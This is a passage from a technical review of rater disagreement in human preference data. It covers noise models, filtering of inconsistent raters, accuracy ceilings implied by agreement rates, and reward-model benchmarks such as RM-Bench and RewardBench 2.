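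Raters' own reasons provide another check. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. This rule keeps unusual but considered readings that a majority vote could discard, but it also keeps mistakes that the annotator still believes. People can also write plausible reasons for choices they made carelessly.

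### Measurement-error models

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine these sources in a statistical model. Its simplest additive form, for rater i judging item j on occasion t, is:

judgement = μ(j) + δ(i, j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here μ is the answer that people share, δ is the rater's own stable reading of that item, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's general tendency (strictness, for example) and σ is momentary error. If each rater sees an item only once, δ and σ always appear together, so no calculation can separate them. Unlike single ratings, comparisons cancel out a rater's strictness, because a strict rater marks both answers down, but they don't cancel out a habit of choosing the longer answer.

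Chew and colleagues also propose a way to decide whether a task has one shared truth or several. They estimate how much people's approval of a label depends on the item, on who gave the label, on who is judging it and on the pairing of those two people. If approval depends mostly on the item, some items are hard for everyone and it is reasonable to assume a single truth. If it depends mostly on the people and how they are paired, raters probably hold different but coherent views.

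On the *VariErr NLI* data, the estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but these estimates don't seem to clearly favour either view. A high variance for judges may only mean that some people approve labels more readily than others. The pairings also include each person judging their own labels, so a bias towards one's own work could produce part of the 0.23. The data come from four people, and Chew and colleagues themselves describe the diagnostic as evidence rather than proof.

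The opposite effects of ambiguity are better evidence for their view. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items (odds ratio 0.68). People in the minority mostly stood by their reading. This evidence may be partly circular, though, because the researchers used the pattern of annotations to identify ambiguous items.

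### Do the ratings contain preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion, and developers should drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is formed on the spot. It contains some information, but developers should ask a better question. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confused or inattentive rater, so developers should repair the task or screen the raters. Only a genuine preference should count fully in training.

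The idea comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer is easier than answering such questions. They expect this problem mainly with value-laden or unfamiliar questions.

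They tested the idea on PRISM and on *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 American raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136. They looked closely at 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same.

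They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

These shares are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences and classified them partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They counted all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes on that basis. Still, the examples show that some scores in a widely used dataset are close to meaningless.

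In PluriHarms, nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared 673 pairs of ratings on similar prompts. They report that 240 of these (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points. But four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance, and in about 106 of the 240 cases, the prompt that was worse by the definitions in the paper's appendix scored higher, as expected. The three prompt pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test. On those, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

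Two of those pairs had different results. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters scored the two questions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences mostly cancelled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would not close that gap. Either the wording biased people in one direction, or the requests were not as equivalent as the researchers thought.

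### Who disappears when developers filter on inconsistency

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale, but both figures need correcting against its appendix. The 13.2 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

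To count label flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with samples from all raters, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the consistent half and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels. The published 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150.

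To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 supposedly indicates weak or absent preferences. This measure doesn't test whether a person would give the same item the same rating twice.

Suppose one rater gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10, while another scores prompts on both themes anywhere from 10 to 90, depending on how dangerous each request is. The first rater gets an inconsistency ratio near 0, and the second gets one near 1. In the same paper's rewording test, raters are expected to score a graphic request about animal cruelty higher than a milder one, but doing so raises their inconsistency ratio.

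Filtering on this measure could therefore remove people with legitimate views. This is a serious concern because raters with high ratios judged prompts less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat that difference as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness, but it could equally mean that people who distinguish between requests on the same topic find more of them acceptable. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter wouldn't obviously exclude one social group, but it would still tend to exclude people with more permissive views.

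Even a proper repeat test can remove real but weak preferences. Someone who leans towards one answer 71% of the time will repeat a choice only 59% of the time, about the rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found for answers rated "slightly better". The paper then tested its models only on the "much better" judgements, which makes the test set cleaner but leaves out the close calls. A developer who filters should compare the average judgements of the people removed with those of the people kept, on items where both groups were consistent. If the groups differ, the filter is removing opinions along with errors. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any such filtering improves a reward model.

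### What divided the MultiPref raters

Zhang and colleagues took pairs of answers on which people disagreed and looked for the causes. In MultiPref, they selected every pair where the four raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one rater expressed more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs qualified, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2 with its high-disagreement samples restored.

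A pair counted as a disagreement if even one rater dissented, so slips alone could produce a figure of that size. If all four raters preferred the same answer but each clicked the wrong one 12% of the time, 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenting vote. Pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers are harder to explain as slips. They made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

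The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
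| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table makes this plausible but can't establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length, including when raters agree, and a rater's preference for the shorter or longer one may change from week to week. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

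Their results on reward models don't depend on those causes. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined grades scored the two answers almost as far apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers (an average gap of 1.34) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57). When raters agreed on a tie, the average gap was 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could warn that raters were divided. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the ordinary reward models they tested scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label barely changed these scores. Language models acting as judges did no better. One picked a winner in 74% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

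### Error or information?

Treating disagreement as error is most justified when a question has a right answer. If four raters split over a proof or a date, at least one is wrong, and averaging or expert review will usually identify who. Statisticians can also add a reliability parameter for each rater, or a difficulty parameter for each item, to the Bradley-Terry model and still produce a single score for each response. Developers also have a practical reason to treat disagreement this way, because they often need one policy, for instance on when to refuse, and can't adopt every rater's view.

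Pluralists reply that a majority vote discards the views of people who made no mistake. *PluriHarms* supports them on one point, because it found that harm ratings depended on the rater as well as the prompt, and that predictions tailored to individuals were significantly more accurate than predictions of the consensus. If individual differences were only random label noise, knowing who the rater was would not have improved the predictions.

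Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise term lumps together people with no opinion and people whose opinion depends on the wording, and that pluralists risk building elaborate models of preferences that never existed. Repeat tests can settle the factual part of this dispute for a given dataset. For example, a rater who still prefers the short answer a month later, with the order reversed, is not choosing it by mistake.

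For the remaining disagreement, developers have to decide whose preferences should count. Stable differences over length or format give little reason to overrule the minority, since giving one user a short answer doesn't affect another user. That reasoning doesn't apply to a stable difference over whether to explain how to override a reactor's safety system, because other people bear the consequences. Developers can't use a measure of consistency to decide whether to follow the permissive raters in that case.

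### A stable 60/40 split

One of the MultiPref prompts asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Suppose 60% of raters always want the short answer and 40% always want the long one. A developer can estimate this split to within about ten percentage points with 100 labels and about one point with 10,000, but the extra labels don't change how many people each answer suits.

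Randomizing between the two answers satisfies fewer people. If a model gives the short answer 60% of the time, to match the votes, it satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people on average, compared with 60% if it always gives the short answer. Randomizing may still be fairer, since the minority sometimes gets the answer it prefers.

The limit depends on the split being stable. The same 60/40 vote can come from quite different populations:

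| What produces the vote | A rater repeats their choice | Two raters agree | People whom the short answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants the short answer, but 40% of clicks are slips | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| Everyone wavers and picks the short answer 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 60% at any one moment |
| 60% always want the short answer, 40% always want the long one | 100% | 52% | 60% |

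The agreement rate is identical in all three rows. The repeat rate distinguishes the stable split from the other two cases, but telling slips from wavering requires attention checks or raters' reasons. A 40% slip rate is unrealistically high, but the same reasoning applies to lower rates.

The 60% limit also applies only to a choice between these two answers. A third answer that puts a short recommendation before the details might suit 80% of people, as might a reply that asks the user how much detail they want. Asking the raters for their reasons might reveal this, but collecting more votes on the original pair would not.

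### What different reward models keep

A majority label records only which answer won, so the necklace pair enters the training data as a win for the short answer, exactly as if all raters had agreed. Training on each individual label preserves the 60/40 split in principle, as a score gap of about 0.4 in the Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't capture why the raters disagreed.

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues' version gives each answer a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. A difference of less than 0.5 between two answers' scores counts as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the distributions until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match the raters' votes.

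Two pairs of answers can have the same average difference, 0.5 in favour of A, but different levels of disagreement among raters. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 48% of raters slightly prefer A, another 48% see a tie and only 2% prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that 50% prefer A, 19% see a tie and 31% prefer B, about half of those strongly. A reward model with one score per answer would treat the two pairs identically.

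In tests on 500 held-out examples from each dataset, this model matched raters' preferences about as often as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and was better at spotting divided pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 instead of 0.458. An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak, so a developer could use the model to choose pairs for more labels but shouldn't rely on it to decide that a pair is uncontroversial.

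The model's normal distribution has a single peak, so it can represent a wide range of opinion but not two separate camps. Careless clicking widens the distribution just as real disagreement does. Even a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split doesn't show which users are in the 40%.

Personalised reward models try to predict that. When a split is stable, a user's own labels can reveal which side they are on, which no number of labels from strangers can do. If each person in the necklace example slips 20% of the time, following one label from each user satisfies 80% of people, and following the majority of three labels from each satisfies about 90%. This assumes that a taste for short answers about necklaces carries over to other topics. It also requires the developer to separate taste from slips using very few labels per person, without a crowd to average out the mistakes.

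Ma, Gao and colleagues (*Personalized RewardBench*, 2026) tested how well current reward models handle individual preferences. For each of 2,830 questions, they had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met a particular user's stated requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. For meeting those requirements, human checkers gave the first set an average score of at least 4.8 out of 5 and the second set below 1.5, but both sets scored above 4.2 for general quality.

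The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. It did this without seeing the user's history, so the pairs must contain clues other than personal taste. The rejected answers scored about half a point lower for general helpfulness, which may be one such clue.

Models designed for personalisation scored lower, at 49–68% depending on the method and subject. A Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base scored 58–61%. But Ma and colleagues had only one question per user, so they had to adapt methods that normally learn from several. The results are therefore better evidence of how little can be learned about a person from one question than of what personalised models could do with a longer history.

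## Turning agreement into a limit on reward-model accuracy

An ordinary reward model gets no information about who will judge a pair of answers, so it predicts the same winner for everyone. When raters disagree on a pair, any prediction contradicts some of them, which limits the model's accuracy. Many researchers treat the rate at which raters agree as that limit. If two people agree on only 73% of pairs, it seems odd that a model could match either of them more often than that. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement "approximates an upper bound for a classifier performance".

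The claim that a model's performance cannot exceed the annotators' agreement rate is false, and believing it can lead researchers to spend money on data they may not need. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in widely cited papers, university lectures and textbook authors' slides. One team had collected a new dataset of word similarities partly because models had already reached the annotators' agreement rate on the older ones, but Richie and colleagues point out that the older datasets might still have been useful. They also cite an earlier review that found 20 systems whose performance exceeded the agreement rate.

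The agreement rate is the lowest value the limit can take. If one rater's choice is used to predict another's, the prediction is right as often as the two agree, and the best possible predictor does at least as well. It usually does better because it can side with the majority on every pair, while an individual rater sometimes makes mistakes or has unusual tastes.

### The accuracy ceiling against one new label

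For a pair of answers, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first, and let d = |2p − 1|. The value of d measures how lopsided the vote is, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Both extremes occur in OpenAI's summarization data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two summaries of a post about a road trip that split 22 votes 11 to 11, and two summaries of a post about dating a married man, one of which got all 22 votes.

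Two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. A model does best by picking the answer that most raters prefer, and it then matches a new rater with probability (1 + d)/2. With E for the average over all pairs:

agreement rate: a = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

accuracy ceiling = (1 + E[d]) / 2

The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach against these labels. The two formulas differ only in the square. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the ceiling is never below the agreement rate. The average of d is also never more than the square root of the average of d², which gives an upper end:

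a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies a ceiling between 73% and 84%, and a rate of 63% implies one between 63% and 75.5%. The position within the range depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs:

| Agreement rate | Mix of pairs | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 73% |
| 73% | Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 84% |
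| 63% | 26% unanimous, 74% evenly split | 63% |
| 63% | Every pair splits 75.5 to 24.5 | 75.5% |

When every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, a model has no advantage over a second rater. Both get the unanimous pairs right and can only guess at the rest. If 46 pairs in 100 are unanimous, each scores 46 plus half of the remaining 54, or 73. When every pair splits 84 to 16, a second rater is in the minority 16% of the time, but a model can always pick the majority answer.

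Real datasets probably fall between these extremes. For example, if raters are unanimous on 32% of pairs, split 80 to 20 on 40% and split evenly on 28%, the agreement rate is again 73% and the ceiling is 78%.

Richie and colleagues' simulation shows the same effect. Two simulated raters sorted items into two classes, with some randomness on every item. Each rater labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, while a simple model trained on their combined labels agreed with them at about 0.35. These values almost exactly match the formulas. For two balanced classes, kappa between two raters is the average of d², which is 0.17 in this set-up, and kappa between a rater and the best possible model is the average of d, which is 0.35.

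A reward model may not reach the ceiling. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues hid one of the two features that the raters relied on, and the model's accuracy could then fall below the raters' agreement rate. A reward model is in a similar position if it can't check a proof but its raters can.

A developer can compare a reward model's accuracy with this range. If the accuracy is below the agreement rate on the same pairs, the model can definitely improve. If it is inside the range, the developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the model can still improve. An accuracy clearly above the upper end suggests either a mistake, such as test labels that leaked into the training data, or a failed assumption. The range also has a margin of error. With an agreement rate of 73% ± 3 points, the upper end could be anywhere from 82% to 86%.

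### Locating the ceiling within the range

To narrow the range, a developer needs at least four raters per pair. With fewer, a dataset of moderately lopsided pairs can't be told from a mixture of unanimous and evenly split ones that has the same agreement rate. The chance that three raters all pick the same answer is (1 + 3d²)/4, which depends only on d², so it contains the same information as the agreement rate. A third rater therefore makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but doesn't help locate the ceiling.

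Treating the observed majority on each pair as the true one can overstate the accuracy a model can reach. Suppose three raters judge each pair by tossing coins. A quarter of the pairs come out 3 to 0 and the rest 2 to 1, so the majority's average share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 75%. The developer would then conclude that a model could reach 75% accuracy, even though nobody can predict these labels better than 50% of the time.

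A safer method is to predict one rater's choice from the majority of the others. The majority is a predictor too, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, apart from sampling error. For example, if raters independently pick the better answer 80% of the time, the majority of three raters matches a fourth rater's choice 74% of the time. That is closer to the true ceiling of 80% than the 68% rate at which two raters agree.

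Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how uncertain such estimates are when annotators are few. The main dataset was GoEmotions, in which an average of 3.4 people labelled the emotion in each text. With the labels grouped into seven classes, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method. The accuracy ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 61% to 74%, so the same classifier could appear to be at its limit or well below it. Ceilings are simpler to estimate for two-way choices than for seven emotions, but one quoted to the nearest percentage point from three raters per pair is still suspect.

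Inoshita also recommends using different raters to estimate the ceiling and to score the model. Otherwise the same accidental votes affect both numbers, and a model can seem to exceed a ceiling that was estimated incorrectly.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that raters judge independently. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed with each other, which would give a ceiling of 95–97%. If they agreed much less often without discussion, no model could predict the labels they gave independently that well.

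These bounds also assume that the two raters come from the same group, but Anthropic's figure of about 63% is the agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. The lower end of the range still holds, because the researchers' choices already predict the crowdworkers' choices about 63% of the time. The upper end of 75.5% does not hold. For example, if the crowdworkers were unanimous on every pair and the researchers chose at random, the two groups would agree half the time, yet a model could learn to predict the crowdworkers perfectly.

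The pairs in the agreement sample need to resemble those in the test set, and the labels need to have gone through the same filters. If a developer filters the test set to remove pairs that raters disagreed on, the accuracy limit rises, and an agreement rate measured before the filtering no longer applies.

The limit also holds only if the model can't tell who did the rating. For the necklace pair, where 60% of raters always want the short answer, a model that doesn't know the rater can be right at most 60% of the time, but one that recognises each rater could be right every time. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that specialists usually agree on 82–88% of recordings of brain activity, but that models did better than that on a collection labelled by a single team. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to copy one team's judgement. The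 same could happen with preference data if a few raters produce most of the labels.

The ceiling still holds when raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because the bias makes their labels easier to predict. But a model can then match the labels without being right about which answer is better.

### One rater, a majority or the truth

A reward model has a different ceiling depending on whether its developer tests it against one rater's label, the majority of several labels or a known correct answer. Inoshita therefore defines a separate ceiling for each way of scoring. With an agreement rate of 73%, the two extreme mixes of pairs give:

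| Mix of pairs | Against one label | Against the majority of three | Against the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 84% | 93% | 97% |

Extra votes make the majority label more predictable when raters tend to prefer one response. A developer who switches from single labels to majority labels may therefore see the reward model's accuracy rise by ten points although the model hasn't changed. When raters are evenly split, the majority of five votes is as unpredictable as a single vote.

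Accuracy against the truth is meaningful only for questions that have a right answer. Suppose each label is right with probability q, the model is right with probability A, and their errors are independent. With two answers to choose from, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = qA + (1 − q)(1 − A)

If raters are right 84% of the time, a perfect model matches only 84% of their labels. A model that is right 94% of the time matches 80% of them. A model that is right 84% of the time, like the raters, matches 73%, which is also how often the raters agree with each other. Under these assumptions, a reward model that matches the raters' labels more often than the raters agree with each other is more accurate than the individual raters.

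A reward model can be more accurate than the raters it learned from. Random errors push its scores in both directions, and if most labels are right, the correct labels influence the scores more than the wrong ones do. The trained model can then pick the right answer in nearly every pair similar to those it trained on, even though each rater still errs 16% of the time.

A rater's habits don't cancel in this way, especially when one person supplies all the labels. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early comparison of ways to build a program that finds noun phrases, seven annotators scored between 83.9 and 92.9 out of 100 against the reference answers. The paper treats these scores as an effective upper bound for any system trained on the annotators' data, and systems trained on one annotator's work came close to that annotator's level. A plausible explanation is that the annotators' errors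 were partly consistent, so the systems learned them too.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) found a way to show that a model is more accurate than its annotators when nobody knows the right answers. They proved that the annotators' average accuracy is at most about the square root of their agreement rate, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make it less likely that another is. If annotators agree 73% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 85%. They also proved that the rate at which a model matches the labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that when a label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the error. If the model's lower bound exceeds the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

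In the example above, this test could never succeed with single labels, because even a perfect model would match only 84% of them. Xu and colleagues therefore compared models with labels that combine several annotators' judgments. They concluded that some models for judging sentiment, and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, very probably already outperformed the average annotator.

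Bias shared by all raters violates the second condition. Suppose every rater prefers a longer but wrong answer on 10% of pairs and the right answer on the rest. The agreement rate and the ceiling are both 100%. A reward model that has learned the bias matches every label, even though it is wrong on 10% of pairs. A model that is always right matches only 90% of the labels, so a developer who compares the two on observed accuracy would choose the worse one.

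Mixing easy and hard pairs causes a subtler error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the chance of a correct label depends on the rater's ability and on how different the answers are, so no single q fits every pair. Suppose the raters and the model are always right on half the pairs, and each is right 60% of the time on the other half. Each is then 80% accurate overall, and the model matches 76% of the labels. Solving the formula for A with q = 0.8 gives 93%, which makes the model look much more accurate than its raters when it is equally accurate. Applying the formula separately to groups of similarly difficult pairs avoids this error.

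### How early reward models compare

OpenAI tested whether its InstructGPT reward models had learned more than the habits of particular raters. It divided its raters into five groups, trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The models matched 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of new raters. The 2.8-point gap suggests that most of what the models learned also applied to other raters.

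The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The published figures are consistent with an accuracy ceiling anywhere from that rate to 84%, so the reward models' room for improvement could have been anything from zero to more than 11 points.

Meta trained two reward models for its 2023 chat model, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and its raters recorded how strongly they preferred an answer. *Llama 2* (2023) reports how often each model matched the raters on its own kind of data:

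| Strength of the rater's preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The average of 63% is well below 94%, but it depends heavily on how many close pairs the test set contains. If Meta had removed the pairs in the bottom two rows, the same helpfulness model would have averaged between 67.5% and 80.7%. *Llama 2* also reports that raters agreed more often on the more distinct pairs, so at least part of the decline in accuracy down the table comes from the labels. Meta argued that accuracy on the distinct pairs matters most for improving the chat model.

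Accuracy on close pairs may have been low because raters were nearly guessing, or because they saw differences that the model missed. The agreement rate on those pairs would help show which. If two raters agreed on 70% of the pairs that one of them had called negligibly different, most of the shortfall would be due to the model. If they agreed on 51%, there may have been little to learn. Meta found that accuracy was still rising as it added data and used larger models, so overall accuracy was probably below the ceiling.

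However, the rows sort pairs only roughly by difficulty, because the person who rates the strength of each preference also makes the choice the model has to predict. Someone who picks an unpopular answer may be less confident and call it only slightly better. That moves surprising labels into the lower rows and makes the pairs in the top row look more predictable than they are.

Meta's helpfulness model also exceeded two published agreement rates. It matched 72.0% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data, where a researcher and a crowdworker agreed about 63% of the time, and 75.5% of the labels in OpenAI's summarization data, where two raters agreed 72% of the time. Meta's training mixture included public preference data, so the model had already seen labels of this kind. The agreement rates were measured on different samples of pairs than the model's accuracy, so neither comparison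 is conclusive, but both results are consistent with the formulas.

Accuracy against human votes was still in this range a year later. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open reward model, on two subsets of a human preference dataset. The model matched 62.9% of votes between similar answers and 61.7% of votes on English prompts. It scored about 70% on RM-Bench and 73% on RewardBench 2, two benchmarks that don't use a rater's preference as the correct answer.

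### Benchmarks with a fixed correct answer

RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 test whether a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one. The benchmarks mostly use pairs built or selected so that one answer has a definite fault, and none uses people's preferences to decide which answer is better.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write most of the right and wrong answers in *RM-Bench*, so that a reward model couldn't pick the right answer just by recognising a stronger model's writing. In the chat section, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each prompt and used answer keys or unit tests to find a correct one and an incorrect one. For safety, the right response is to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that sound alarming,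 such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The hardest are those in which the wrong answer has the more impressive style. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

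JudgeBench covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *FastGuide* (2026) describes each example as a pair of responses from the same model, one of which is objectively correct. GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, gave reward models four answers per prompt in five of the benchmark's six sections. Exactly one is right, so guessing scores 25%. Each section has its own way of deciding which answer is right:

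| Section | What decides the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models independently judge each answer and must agree |
| Precise instructions | A program checks a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | A majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check of every example |
| Safety | Written rules on when to comply, applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check |
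| Focus | Three answers come from a deliberately altered prompt and miss the point |
| Ties | The researchers wrote questions with several correct answers |

The ties section contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct color above every wrong answer and doesn't strongly prefer red to green. A reward model that copied a person's preference for a favorite color would lose points.

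On RewardBench 2, a model must pick the best of four answers, which is harder than picking the better of two. A model that ranks the best answer above any given wrong one 94% of the time ranks it above all three only about 83% of the time, if its errors are independent. RewardBench 2 scores are therefore not comparable with those on the other two benchmarks, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

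Scores have risen quickly. When RM-Bench appeared, the best reward model averaged 70.1%, and accuracy fell to 46.6%, worse than guessing, when style favoured the wrong answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the best reward models reached only about 64% in early tests on JudgeBench. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the human preferences in HelpSteer3 and reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, so human preferences had taught the models a good deal about which answers are correct.

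In June 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, published results for a judge that can look up grading rules and reference answers and run code before it decides. They tested it with two underlying language models, of 27 billion and 122 billion parameters, and compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion:

| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
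|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | About 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skill-RM, 27B | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM, 122B | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |

No model leads on all three. Even if the JudgeBench scores cover all 620 pairs, each has a margin of error of about three points, so the models' order on that benchmark is uncertain. Scores also differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork model scored 98.4% on the focus section of RewardBench 2 but 66.3% on precise instructions.

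### Why rater disagreement doesn't cap these scores

If two raters agree 73% of the time, a reward model can predict a new rater's choice at most 84% of the time, because that choice is partly unpredictable. This limit doesn't apply to unit tests, which give the same result every time. If a wrong program fails its test, a reward model can learn to reject it with certainty, even if half of all raters would have overlooked the bug. A score of 92.8% on RM-Bench therefore doesn't contradict agreement rates of 70–80% in human preference data.

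Errors in the answer key set the limit instead. If 5% of the keys to two-answer questions are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 95%. The formula for observed accuracy applies here too, with q as the share of correct keys, and shared errors can again inflate the score. In the factuality section of RewardBench 2, two language models could both mark an answer that repeats a myth as accurate, and a reward model that made the same mistake would gain a point. Malik and colleagues checked a sample of these judgements by hand, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

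The original RewardBench shows how such errors can affect scores. Wang and colleagues report that the best models scored above 95% on it, but that some of its pairs contained unintended clues. In the mathematics section, correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while incorrect ones put it after the words "# Answer", so a reward model could pick the correct solution by its layout without doing any mathematics. For some chat prompts, GPT-4 had labelled the correct answer, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

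Human judgement also affects the answer key where the right answer is a matter of policy. Whether a model should refuse a request is partly a question of values, and Malik and colleagues took a conservative approach in areas where users might disagree. This makes the answer key consistent, so disagreement among raters no longer lowers the maximum score. But a developer with a different refusal policy could reasonably reject some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct.

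The benchmarks also leave out most pairs on which raters disagree for good reasons. They would exclude the two necklace answers, for instance, because neither is wrong. A reward model could therefore score 95% on all three benchmarks and still agree with only 60% of raters on whether the 53-word or the 356-word necklace answer is better.

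## Testing whether more labels will remove the noise

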